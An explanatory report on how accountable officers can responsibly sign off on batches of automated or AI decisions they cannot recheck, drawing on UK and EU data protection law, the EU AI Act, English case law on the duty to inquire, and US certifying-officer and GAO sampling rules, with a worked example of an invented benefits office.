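# How accountable officials can sign off on automated decisions they cannot check themselves

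## Why people sign for decisions they cannot check

Public agencies, insurers, banks and technology companies use computer systems to make or recommend decisions, and in many of these organisations a named person still has to approve the result. This person, the accountable officer, answers for the decisions by law, contract or office. The officer's sign-off is their recorded acceptance of a decision, a batch of decisions or the use of a system. Often the officer cannot re-verify a decision, that is, work out independently from the original facts whether it is right. But the officer can have assurance, which is evidence, produced by a stated method, that justifies relying on something one has not checked oneself.

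Accountable officers work in many kinds of organization. In the US federal government, certifying officers approve payments from public funds and can be personally liable for improper ones. Health insurers employ doctors to approve the denial of claims that software has flagged, and some of those doctors have approved denials in bulk. In British banks, senior managers answer for the parts of the business they run. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, reminded firms that this does not change when they use AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). At the AI company Anthropic, staff specialists draft a report on the risks of the company's models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated Responsible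 Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy.

Officials have long signed for work they have not redone. The head of a department with forty clerks does not repeat their work. But many of the clerks' mistakes are unrelated to each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that copies of a single AI agent share their flaws, so the same failure can recur across all of them at once, which does not happen with a staff of independently minded employees.

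*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes naming a person responsible for every major decision at the companies building the most advanced AI, because otherwise decisions are left to committees where nobody in particular is responsible. The proposed record would also show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand and whether anyone could still stop it.

However, simply naming a responsible person can make things worse. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on the limits of human review, cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for an automated system without meaningful control over it. To avoid this, according to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), the approver must be able to see what is uncertain about a recommendation and have a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse it. *The Ineliminable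 Anchor* (2026) similarly holds that responsibility has to match actual control in medical sign-off, judicial decisions and the release of safety-critical engineering.

### A benefits office with 20,000 renewals a month

In an invented benefits office, 20,000 people's payments come up for renewal every month. A model reads each person's declared income, household details and supporting documents, and recommends continuing or stopping the payment. In a typical month it recommends continuing 18,000 payments and stopping 2,000. One named officer signs the whole batch, and the office then acts on the recommendations.

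The model can wrongly stop payments to someone who still qualifies, or continue them to someone who no longer does. A wrongful stop immediately harms one household, often one with no savings. The office can pay the arrears three months later, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. A wrongful continuation costs public money, a loss spread over all taxpayers, and the recipient may later face a demand to repay money already spent.

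The two errors also differ in how people discover them. People who wrongly lose a payment have a reason to complain, but most who wrongly keep one do not, and some do not know anything is wrong.

The error rate is the share of decisions in a given group that are wrong, so it can vary greatly with the group chosen. Suppose 400 of the month's 20,000 decisions are wrong. That is an error rate of 2%, which may sound tolerable. But if 300 of those errors are wrongful stops, then 15% of the 2,000 stops are wrong, compared with roughly half a per cent of the continuations. An officer who hears only the 2% figure can't tell how many of the households about to lose their income would lose it by mistake.

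### What prevents the officer from checking

The most obvious obstacle is the number of cases. If a proper check takes half an hour, a batch of 20,000 cases needs 10,000 hours of work. An officer with 150 working hours in the month and no other duties could spend 27 seconds on each case.

Naito puts this as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review, L the time one review takes at the required depth, and C the reviewing time available. Real review is possible only if V × L ≤ C. When V × L exceeds C, some files go unread or every file is read less thoroughly, and either way the probability d that review finds an error falls. If each output has a probability p of being wrong, the institution finds V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). In the benefits office, with 400 wrong decisions and a review that finds a tenth of them, the officer learns of 40 errors and cannot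 tell from those that another 360 were missed.

Naito is sceptical of the obvious answer, hiring more reviewers, where anyone may submit material and the volume keeps growing, as with patent applications or court filings. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewing capacity delays the shortfall by 2.6 years. The inequality is a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated on a real institution, and Naito excludes settings where the institution controls its own caseload. A benefits office is closer to those settings, since its renewals follow from its own list of recipients. It could in principle hire the 67 or so full-time reviewers it would need, but they would then be doing by hand all the work it bought the model to do. It is more practical to check fewer files properly. At half an hour each, one reviewer can check 300 in a month.

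Officials may also have too little time for each case, a separate problem that often accompanies high volume. According to research that Naito cites, when promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are on average less valid. Sometimes the constraint is a deadline that extra staff cannot help meet, such as when an employer needs three weeks to confirm a wage but the payment run closes in three days. Postponing the step that is hard to reverse does help, for example by continuing to pay while the inquiry runs. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* argues more generally that when an approver cannot get adequate access to the grounds of a decision, making the commitment smaller or easier to reverse may be more defensible than adding documentation.

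An officer with few cases and plenty of time may still lack the expertise to check them. Reid and colleagues contrast software, where a program can test whether code works, with law, where checking an answer takes a qualified practitioner. Some of the benefits office's renewals will depend on a medical report that an administrator cannot judge, however much time they have. The remedy is a qualified reviewer, but the officer then relies on the reviewer's judgement instead of the model's output, and needs some evidence of how good that judgement is.

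A fourth obstacle is that the system may be opaque, either because the supplier keeps its workings secret or because the model has so many numerical parameters that nobody, including the supplier, can trace how it reached an answer. The officer can still check a single renewal against the payslip and the rules, but cannot predict from the system's design how it will handle the next case, as one can with a simple formula. Adding more file reviewers will not solve this. The officer needs access to the system, or tests by someone who has access, and should be careful about how much the tests establish. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), which concerns the safety of advanced AI models, argues that current substitutes for real verification are informative, but that people routinely treat them as more conclusive than they are.

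Finally, the facts that would show whether a decision was right may arrive late or never. If an insurer denies a treatment and the patient goes without it, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. Reid and colleagues give the example of long-range planning, where there is no ground truth for whether a plan was the best one, and early errors compound in every later step. Since the officer cannot check such facts before signing, they can approve the decision for a limited period, watch what happens and keep the power to reverse it. Or they can sign a narrower statement, such as that a claimant met the income rule on 1 March, which somebody can check in March, instead of a prediction that the claimant will be back in work by the autumn.

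The obstacles have different remedies, so an officer has to know which one applies before asking for help. A sample of 300 files is no use if nobody in the office is competent to judge them, and a panel of specialists does little to help an officer meet a deadline.

### One case, a batch or a system

An officer may sign for a single case, a batch of cases or the use of a system, and each needs different evidence.

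A doctor who approves a single denial accepts a decision about one patient. The relevant evidence is in that patient's records, which the doctor can usually open.

The benefits officer accepts 20,000 decisions with one signature. Nobody can honestly certify that a batch that size has no errors. The officer can responsibly accept only a statement about the batch as a whole, such as how many decisions are likely to be wrong and what kinds of errors to expect.

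An official who approves the use of a system is approving decisions that no one has made yet, about people who may not have applied yet. That approval can go out of date, so it needs to be reviewed. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires Australian government agencies to have a registered "accountable use case owner" for every use of AI covered by the government's policy. The owner assesses the likely impact of the use, monitors the use regularly and re-validates the assessment when required. Anthropic's two signatories also approve the use of a system, based on risk reports that the company commits to renewing every three to six months.

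These approvals often belong to different people. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* separates commissioning a system, maintaining the evidence about it, approving its use and acting on its output. In the benefits office, a director might approve the model in January, the officer sign a batch each month and a caseworker sign the reply to an individual appeal. This division can leave the model unchecked if the director relies on the monthly officer to notice faults while the officer takes the director's approval as proof that the model works.

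Researchers disagree about how much the signer must personally understand. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if an AI system could verify its own answers perfectly, high-stakes fields would still need someone who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) says engineers should be able to govern aims, acceptable risk and exceptional decisions without reproducing every step that AI agents take. The first standard suits a doctor with one patient's file, but an officer who signs 20,000 renewals at once cannot meet it. For that officer, the second is more realistic, provided that the evidence about risk is good.

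*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives of the Bank of England and of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, meaning a person involved in the individual decisions. There is a case for that view, since a person who approves every item may add very little. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that formal human authorisation may not guarantee that a human makes the decision.

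### Evidence about a group, and evidence from outside the model

Evidence about a batch rarely shows whether a particular decision is right. An officer who knows that 15% of 2,000 stopped payments were stopped wrongly knows that about 300 households should have kept their payments, but not which ones. The office also cannot justify stopping one person's payments by pointing out that 85% of stops are correct, because that person's entitlement depends on their own income. Batch evidence can settle individual cases when a fault affects an identifiable group. For example, if the model reads fortnightly wages as weekly ones, it doubles the income of everyone paid fortnightly. Once the office discovers this, it can pull every file with a fortnightly payslip and correct each one.

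One correct file is likewise hardly any evidence about the other 19,999, and a hundred files may not be much better if somebody chose them. A supplier will demonstrate cases that went well. Appeals come only from people who lost something and had the energy to object, so they include almost no wrongful continuations. A random sample avoids this bias by leaving the choice to chance. In the simplest kind, every decision in the batch has the same probability of selection. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen renewals and find six wrong, 2% is a fair estimate of the error rate for the whole batch, though another 300 would probably have given a slightly different count.

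Any check on a model's answer has to rest on something other than the model's own account of it. A model that recommends stopping a payment may also give a reason ("income above the limit") and a figure ("97% certain"). The same process produces all three. If the model has misread the payslip, the reason will repeat the misreading, and the 97% may have been computed from it. Reid and colleagues say one known weakness of large language models, the text-generating systems behind most current AI agents, is that they often misstate their confidence.

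Asking the model again is a partial remedy. Some methods ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer, while others have several models debate it. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* calls their results promising. These methods help with errors that vary between attempts, but they cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. For example, a model that always mistakes fortnightly pay for weekly pay will give the same wrong income every time.

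Evidence from outside the model comes from a source that does not share the model's mistake, such as a caseworker who checks the payslip against the rules, an employer who confirms the wage, or a tax record. A second model may or may not share the mistake. Naito objects that a checking system that can be wrong also needs to be checked, and that an officer who approves a decision by relying on an untested checker certifies something nobody has reviewed.

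## What the law expects the signer to know

English courts have long required public officials to inform themselves before they decide. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC* (1976). Its rule binds public authorities, so it would apply to the benefits officer but not to a doctor at a private insurer. Data protection law and financial regulation add duties, many of which also apply to private firms.

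### The duty to inquire

The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with non-selective comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had little time to choose pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan. The Lords ruled against him.

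Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked two questions. The first was whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the correct question. He had to consider whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead at all; doubting that the selection procedure would be satisfactory was not enough. The second was whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer that question. He knew about the teachers' threat, but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them. Lawyers now also call the duty to take such steps the duty of sufficient inquiry (*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, 2023).

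A benefits officer should ask whether each person still meets the conditions for payment. An officer who asks only whether the model's recommendations look plausible is asking the wrong question. One who has heard that the model sometimes misreads payslips, but has not found out how often, is in much the same position as the Secretary of State.

Later cases limit the duty. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what inquiries to make and how far to take them. An authority does not break the law merely because more inquiry would have been sensible. The court applies the *Wednesbury* standard, an English test of irrationality, and intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The missing information must be so important that the decision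 is irrational without it. In *Balajigari* (2019), an immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

So the officer does not have to recheck 20,000 files. But the share of wrongful stops would be hard to dismiss as a minor detail when 2,000 households stand to lose their income. The officer's discretion also varies between cases in the batch. There is little discretion when a fixed income limit settles the case, but if the office may keep paying somebody in hardship, the officer needs to know about the hardship, which may not appear in the model's input data.

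### Whether the duty covers the AI system

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the official should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How far the inquiry should go depends on the statute granting the official's power and on how heavily the official relies on the system. Machine learning systems find patterns in existing data and apply them to new cases, so their reliability depends on the quality of that data, their design and how well they were tested, none of which an official can learn from a claimant's file.

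A model can be reliable without being suitable. If the supplier trained the benefits model on the office's past decisions, the model would predict what caseworkers used to do. It might reproduce those decisions almost perfectly and still be unsuitable, because if the income limit changed in April, it could go on applying the old one. A model that applies the current rules but misreads one payslip in ten is suitable but unreliable.

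Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, argues that the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is sufficient and suggests a more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can meet this concern because the information needed for a rational decision depends on the circumstances. If an authority relies substantially on a model, information about the model may become central, and the authority then has to find out more even though the court's threshold stays the same.

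The two views would probably lead to the same result if an office never tested its model, but they could differ if it relied on the supplier's test results from another region. A court applying *Wednesbury* might accept that a reasonable authority could have been satisfied with those results, while a more searching court might ask why nobody had tested the model on local cases. Huq's approach is easier for judges to adopt because it needs no new test, but it lets the authority, which may have bought the system to save money, decide first how much to find out. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, examined in a lecture where judicial review is not yet well suited to automated decisions. Until the courts settle the point, an officer who prepares for Craig's test will also be ready for the ordinary one.

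Other public law duties may call for more specific information. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) covers the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to consider the effect of their work on groups such as women and ethnic minorities. In *Bridges* (2020) the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's wish to keep its data secret did not excuse the force. The benefits officer would therefore need more than an overall error rate if the errors might fall mainly on one group.

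### When a signature counts as human involvement

People's rights under data protection law also depend on whether a human really took part in the decision. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced part of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with new Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. They cover "significant" decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C entitles the person to information about it, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result.

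These safeguards do not apply when there is meaningful human involvement, even if, as Huq points out, AI materially influences the outcome. An organisation may therefore be tempted to add a signature and treat the decision as a human one.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what counts as meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should consider the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to alter it. They should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data behind the decision. This should happen for every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human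 involvement. Human involvement in designing the system doesn't count either. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, an automatic clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

By this standard, the benefits officer's monthly signature is not meaningful involvement in any individual decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes people who actively take part in a system's operation from supervisors who intervene only when necessary, and the officer is at best a supervisor.

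The office could have caseworkers decide all 2,000 proposed stops. At half an hour each, that is 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time reviewers. The 18,000 continuations would still be automated, because the ICO takes the view in *Meaningful human involvement*, its guidance on recruitment, that review has to cover every candidate, not just the highest scorers. But few people are likely to contest a decision to keep paying them. Alternatively, the office could accept that all 20,000 decisions are automated and provide the Article 22C safeguards for everyone.

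Fully automating decisions may be unlawful for people whose files contain medical reports. Article 22B prohibits significant decisions from being made solely by automated means if they rest even partly on health data or other specially protected data, unless the person has given explicit consent or there is a substantial public interest. In the public interest case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. If the officer's signature is the only human involvement and neither exception applies, stopping these people's payments is unlawful even if every decision to stop them is correct.

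Reviewing a random sample of 300 files would still help the officer meet Huq's version of the duty to inquire, but the other 19,700 decisions would remain automated.

Some of these requirements could change. In November 2026, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), and Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Anyone assessing human involvement must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The legal definition of profiling, quoted in LOTI's report for London councils, *Humans in the lead* (2026), includes using personal data to analyse someone's economic situation or health, so it probably covers the benefits model. A much looser rule exempts the intelligence services' decisions from the restrictions on automation if the process merely includes an opportunity for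 a human to accept, reject or influence the decision.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", as quoted in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick also cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight, in which Green argues that such policies often give people tasks that the evidence suggests they cannot perform reliably.

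An officer who cannot check decisions cannot form an independent view of each one, so the committee's standard has to apply to somebody else, such as the caseworkers. They could meet it more easily if they assessed each file before seeing the model's recommendation.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also criticises AI developers' freedom to pass liability to organisations that use their systems and are often less able to identify the risks. The committee wants due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain and prior approval for high-risk systems, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). These measures would help a signer who depends on the supplier for information. But they are only recommendations, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human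 Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

### Automated decisions in EU law

The UK now generally permits significant automated decisions if the safeguards are in place, whereas Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the article's three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. European data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. Their guidelines require human involvement to be more than "a token review".

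The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders and others. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A person's later signature therefore does not necessarily take the decision out of Article 22. If an officer in an EU country approved nearly every stop that a supplier's model recommended, a court could reasonably ask whether the model had made the decisions. The officer should know how often anyone departs from the recommendations, and why.

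People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025, the court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to the competent authority or court rather than refuse. In May 2025, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. An officer whose supplier will not disclose how the model works may be unable to give this explanation.

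Two cases about Uber show what happens when human review is weak or missing. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered claims from drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about 825 million euros over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there was no human review. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, and software could suspend accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824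 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* states that the fine was also for failing to inform drivers adequately. Uber has appealed.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

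Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor each system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Under Article 86, a person who believes a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help.

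The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for these duties to start. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits, so an officer should check the current text for the date.

### Senior managers and models in finance

Under UK financial law, if a bank breaks a rule in an area that a senior manager is responsible for, the regulator can take action against the manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The manager does not have to guarantee that every automated decision is right, whereas a US certifying officer may have to repay an improper payment. But the manager needs to be able to show, perhaps years later, what they knew about the system and what they did about it.

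This approach fits the view of the Bank of England and Financial Stability Board executives who would prioritise overall accountability over having a person involved in every automated decision. It also gives the manager a reason to ask for better evidence than a record that somebody clicked "approve".

US bank regulators described such evidence in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. They called for "effective challenge" of a bank's models, meaning critical analysis by people who understand a model well enough to find its weaknesses, are independent of those who built it, and have enough influence to get it changed. They also expected banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes. A manager could show that they took reasonable steps much more convincingly with a report on these checks than with a supplier's assurance that the model is accurate.

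### What the signer needs to know

No single officer is subject to all of these rules, but together they call for the knowledge listed below. A model's confidence score, a number estimating how likely its answer is to be right, provides very little of that knowledge.

| What the signer needs to know | Where the requirement comes from | Could a confidence score answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What question the law asks, and whether the system answers that question | *Tameside*; Huq on suitability | No |
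| How often the system is wrong, and which groups its errors affect | Huq on reliability; the equality duty | Partly, if someone has compared the scores with correct answers |
| What the system cannot do, and when to disregard it | ICO draft guidance; AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Partly, since a low score can identify a doubtful case |
| Who reviewed each decision, and whether they could change it in time | UK GDPR, Article 22A; EU GDPR, Article 22 | No |
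| How the office will explain a decision, and how the person can contest it | UK GDPR, Article 22C; *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*; AI Act, Article 86 | No |
| Whether the system still works as it did when someone approved it | AI Act, Article 26; the duty to take reasonable steps | No, though a sudden change in scores is a reason to look |

A score of 97% indicates reliability only if about 97 in every 100 answers with that score turn out to be right, and someone has to check the facts of those cases to find out.

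## How US officers came to certify payments made by computers

Certifying officers in the US federal government have had the benefits officer's problem for decades. They must personally repay improper payments that they certify, but since the 1970s computers have produced many of the payments they sign for in batches too large for anyone to examine. *Assuring Accurate and Legal Payments*, a 1980 paper from the Joint Financial Management Improvement Program (JFMIP), proposed a way to make their signatures meaningful again. JFMIP brought together the Treasury, the White House budget office, the federal personnel office and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office.

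### Liability and relief

Congress first made named officials accountable for public money in 1789. Those officials knew at first hand what the government had ordered and received. By the 1940s, clerks were checking each voucher, the document that supports a payment, against contracts and receipts, and the certifying officer supervised the clerks. An act of 1941 set out the officer's duties, which are now in the U.S. Code under *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* (31 U.S.C. 3528). The officer is responsible for the facts in a voucher, the arithmetic and the legality of the payment, and must repay any payment that is wrong because of an inaccurate or misleading certificate. GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) explains that this liability is strict, meaning that it arises as soon as the improper payment goes out, whether or not the officer was careless.

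The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may relieve the officer of liability on either of two grounds. The first is that the officer relied on official records, did not know the correct information and could not have discovered it "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". The second is that the government incurred the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for it. The Comptroller General may still refuse relief if the agency has not tried hard enough to recover the money.

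The first ground resembles the English duty of inquiry in *Tameside*, except that here officers risk their own money. In GAO's *B-254385*, a National Science Foundation officer had relied on a magnetic payment tape that proved inaccurate. GAO granted relief because nothing suggested that the officer had reason to suspect a system failure. In *U.S. Forest Service* (2004), GAO refused relief to an officer who had certified $5,631.85 in duplicate payments for emergency equipment during a forest fire, working from carbon copies of invoices that she had already certified.

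It is unclear how much GAO's relief now protects certifying officers. The Treasury booklet *Now That You're a Certifying Officer* (Financial Management Service, 2007) reports that in 1991 the Justice Department found it unconstitutional for statutes to give the Comptroller General this kind of power. The booklet warns officers that a GAO decision does not relieve them of legal liability, and that each agency must assess the liability of its own officers. GAO nevertheless continued to decide such cases, including the Forest Service one, and the power is still in the statute.

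### What the officers were checking in 1980

JFMIP's staff studied 36 payment systems in 16 departments and agencies, which together paid out $200 billion a year. In one of them, a records examiner at the fourth-lowest grade of the federal pay scale certified 1.2 million payments a month, worth $350 million. The examiner compared the totals on a detailed computer listing with those on a summary, and signed if they matched. This check might reveal a missing page, but not a payment to someone who had died. The examiner did not know that signing meant attesting that the payments were legal, or that it carried personal liability.

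Other officers in large automated systems said they spent at most 15 minutes or half an hour a day on certification. JFMIP asked officials at 13 departments and agencies whether certifying officers received adequate assurance, and seven said no.

Agencies reviewed their systems but focused mainly on the computers. They rarely examined how field offices prepared and converted the data, and in many cases nobody checked the authorising signatures on the original documents. One very large system had no documentation, and nobody could explain it in detail. A benefits office would make the same mistake about data preparation if it tested its model on clean digital records and ignored how staff type in the payslips.

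### The assurance plan

JFMIP accepted that the officers had to rely on payment systems, and proposed that agencies write an assurance plan for each system to justify that reliance. Each agency's head would appoint a System Assurance Officer, normally the controller or someone with similar skills. The plan would divide the system into areas such as design, data entry and processing, and name the official responsible for each.

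These officials would review their areas at least once a year, and also after a major change to the system or when a key official changed. Each would confirm either that the area was working properly or that it had faults that could cause improper payments. The System Assurance Officer would combine the confirmations with other evidence and tell the certifying officers whether they could rely on the system.

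Because the people who build and run a system want to keep it running, JFMIP called for periodic independent review in addition to their word. The review would cover the whole system, from the first document to the final payment. JFMIP also called for audit trails, records that let a reviewer trace any payment back to its origin. Agencies could set error tolerance levels in consultation with GAO, since eliminating every error could cost more than it saved. They would still have to recover wrong payments, and the tolerance would not excuse dishonesty.

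A certifying officer who has not received the assurance should not sign. The System Assurance Officer would then certify the payments until someone had corrected the system, so that urgent payments such as pensions and wages could continue. In the benefits office, the monthly officer could decline to sign in April if nobody had confirmed that the model was using the new income limit. The director who approved the model might then have to sign.

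### Which proposals the government adopted

GAO adopted the policy that officers may rely on a system if they have evidence that it works, though GAO had developed much of this idea before JFMIP did. In a 1977 report, GAO argued that when a system is automated, the evidence must be about the system rather than the individual transaction. It said officers should receive information showing that the system works, and agencies should review the system at least once a year and check major changes between reviews.

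GAO's *B-234828* (1989) applied these criteria to Treasury software that corrected addresses on cheques and would occasionally send one to the wrong place. Officers could normally expect relief if the software was generally reliable and the agency tested and reviewed it periodically. GAO (1993) covered reliance on systems in its manual for federal agencies. In a later case, it considered whether the agency had given its certifying officers documents showing that the system worked.

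The Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982 also requires agency heads to evaluate their internal controls periodically. Under GAO's manual, they should report the results, where practicable, in a form that suits certifying officers.

The office of System Assurance Officer seems to have been less successful. It does not appear in the Department of Defense's *Certifying Officers, Departmental Accountable Officials, and Review Officials* (2022), a detailed regulation on who may certify payments and what they are liable for. The regulation instead requires administrators to ensure that their systems comply with federal financial management law, and certifying officers may rely on data from reliable systems approved in this way. But someone who certifies a whole file of payments is still liable for every voucher in it that nobody has certified individually.

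### Sampling and GAO's cost test

GAO's *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling* (1988) traces the present law to a 1963 ruling by the Comptroller General that, without authority from Congress, relying on a sampling plan would not relieve a certifying officer of liability. Congress granted that authority in 1964.

Under the U.S. Code's *Audits by agencies* (31 U.S.C. 3521), the head of an agency may use statistical sampling to audit vouchers when it will save money. An officer who relies on the procedure in good faith is not liable for a wrong payment that went unexamined because it was not in the sample. The officer and the agency head must still try diligently to recover the money, and the recipient still owes it. This protection does not cover a voucher that reviewers examined and wrongly approved.

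The Comptroller General may set a dollar ceiling on the vouchers that agencies sample. The ceiling was $1,000 in 1988 and $2,500 by 2003. It was still $2,500 in the 2022 defence regulation, which the Department of Defense replaced with a new edition in October 2024. The copy of the statute that the Government Publishing Office authenticated in February 2026 lists no amendment to the sampling provisions in 2025 or 2026. The statute contains no figure, so the ceiling can change without new legislation, and an officer should confirm the current amount before relying on it.

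GAO's test of whether sampling saves money compares the cost of examining every voucher with the cost of examining the sample plus the projected losses from errors in the rest. Suppose there are N vouchers and n of them are in the sample. Each examination costs c, a share p of the unexamined vouchers is wrong, and each error loses an average of L. Sampling saves money if

n × c + (N − n) × p × L < N × c.

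If every examination costs the same and finds any error present, this simplifies to p × L < c, meaning that leaving a voucher unexamined must cost less on average than examining it. The break-even error rate is c / L. GAO calls the point at or below which savings occur the "tolerable error rate", so the term has a purely financial meaning here.

Of the benefits office's 18,000 continuations, 100 are wrong. If a check costs £20 and each wrongful continuation loses £600, checking them all would cost £360,000. Checking 300 would cost £6,000 and leave an expected loss of £59,000 on the other 17,700, so sampling is far cheaper. Checking every case would break even at an error rate of 3.3%, about six times the actual rate.

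The test is a poor guide to the 2,000 stops because GAO designed it to protect public money, and a wrongful stop may even look like a saving. If the office instead counts the harm to the household, and 15% of stops are wrong, checking every stop is worthwhile when the average wrongful stop does more than £133 of harm.

### Two sampling plans that GAO refused

GAO has been willing to waive the ceiling for a sound plan. In 1988 it did not object in principle when the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, wanted to sample utility bills above the ceiling. But it could not approve the plan, because the agency intended to check only the bills that exceeded its own estimates. Bills below the estimates could also be wrong, and nobody would know how many were. The benefits office would have the same gap in its evidence if caseworkers reviewed only the renewals that the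 model marked as doubtful.

The Defense Finance and Accounting Service (DFAS), which pays military contractors, later asked to raise the ceiling from $2,500 to $500,000. Its contract payment office in Columbus, Ohio, handled about 78,000 vouchers a month, worth $7.2 billion. Some 55,000 of these were above $2,500, so the rules required DFAS to examine every one before payment. The independent review team had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff and examined about 1,500. Over ten months, DFAS recorded errors on 2,019 of 15,021 reviewed invoices (13.4%), including overpayments of about $4.8 million.

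Under the proposed plan, the team would examine every manually processed voucher of $500,000 or more. It would examine a statistical sample of the rest, which included vouchers of any size that the computer had approved automatically. DFAS expected to review 53% of the dollars instead of 6.5%, and to save $4.2 million a year.

GAO refused in August 2003. Reviewers had used their own judgement to select vouchers, and DFAS had not documented how it chose the monthly sample sizes, which ranged from 985 to 1,894, so nobody could project the 13.4% onto the other vouchers. DFAS had also counted only the first error on each invoice. Its data could therefore show what share of the reviewed invoices had a mistake, but not the total cost of the mistakes, which the cost test requires.

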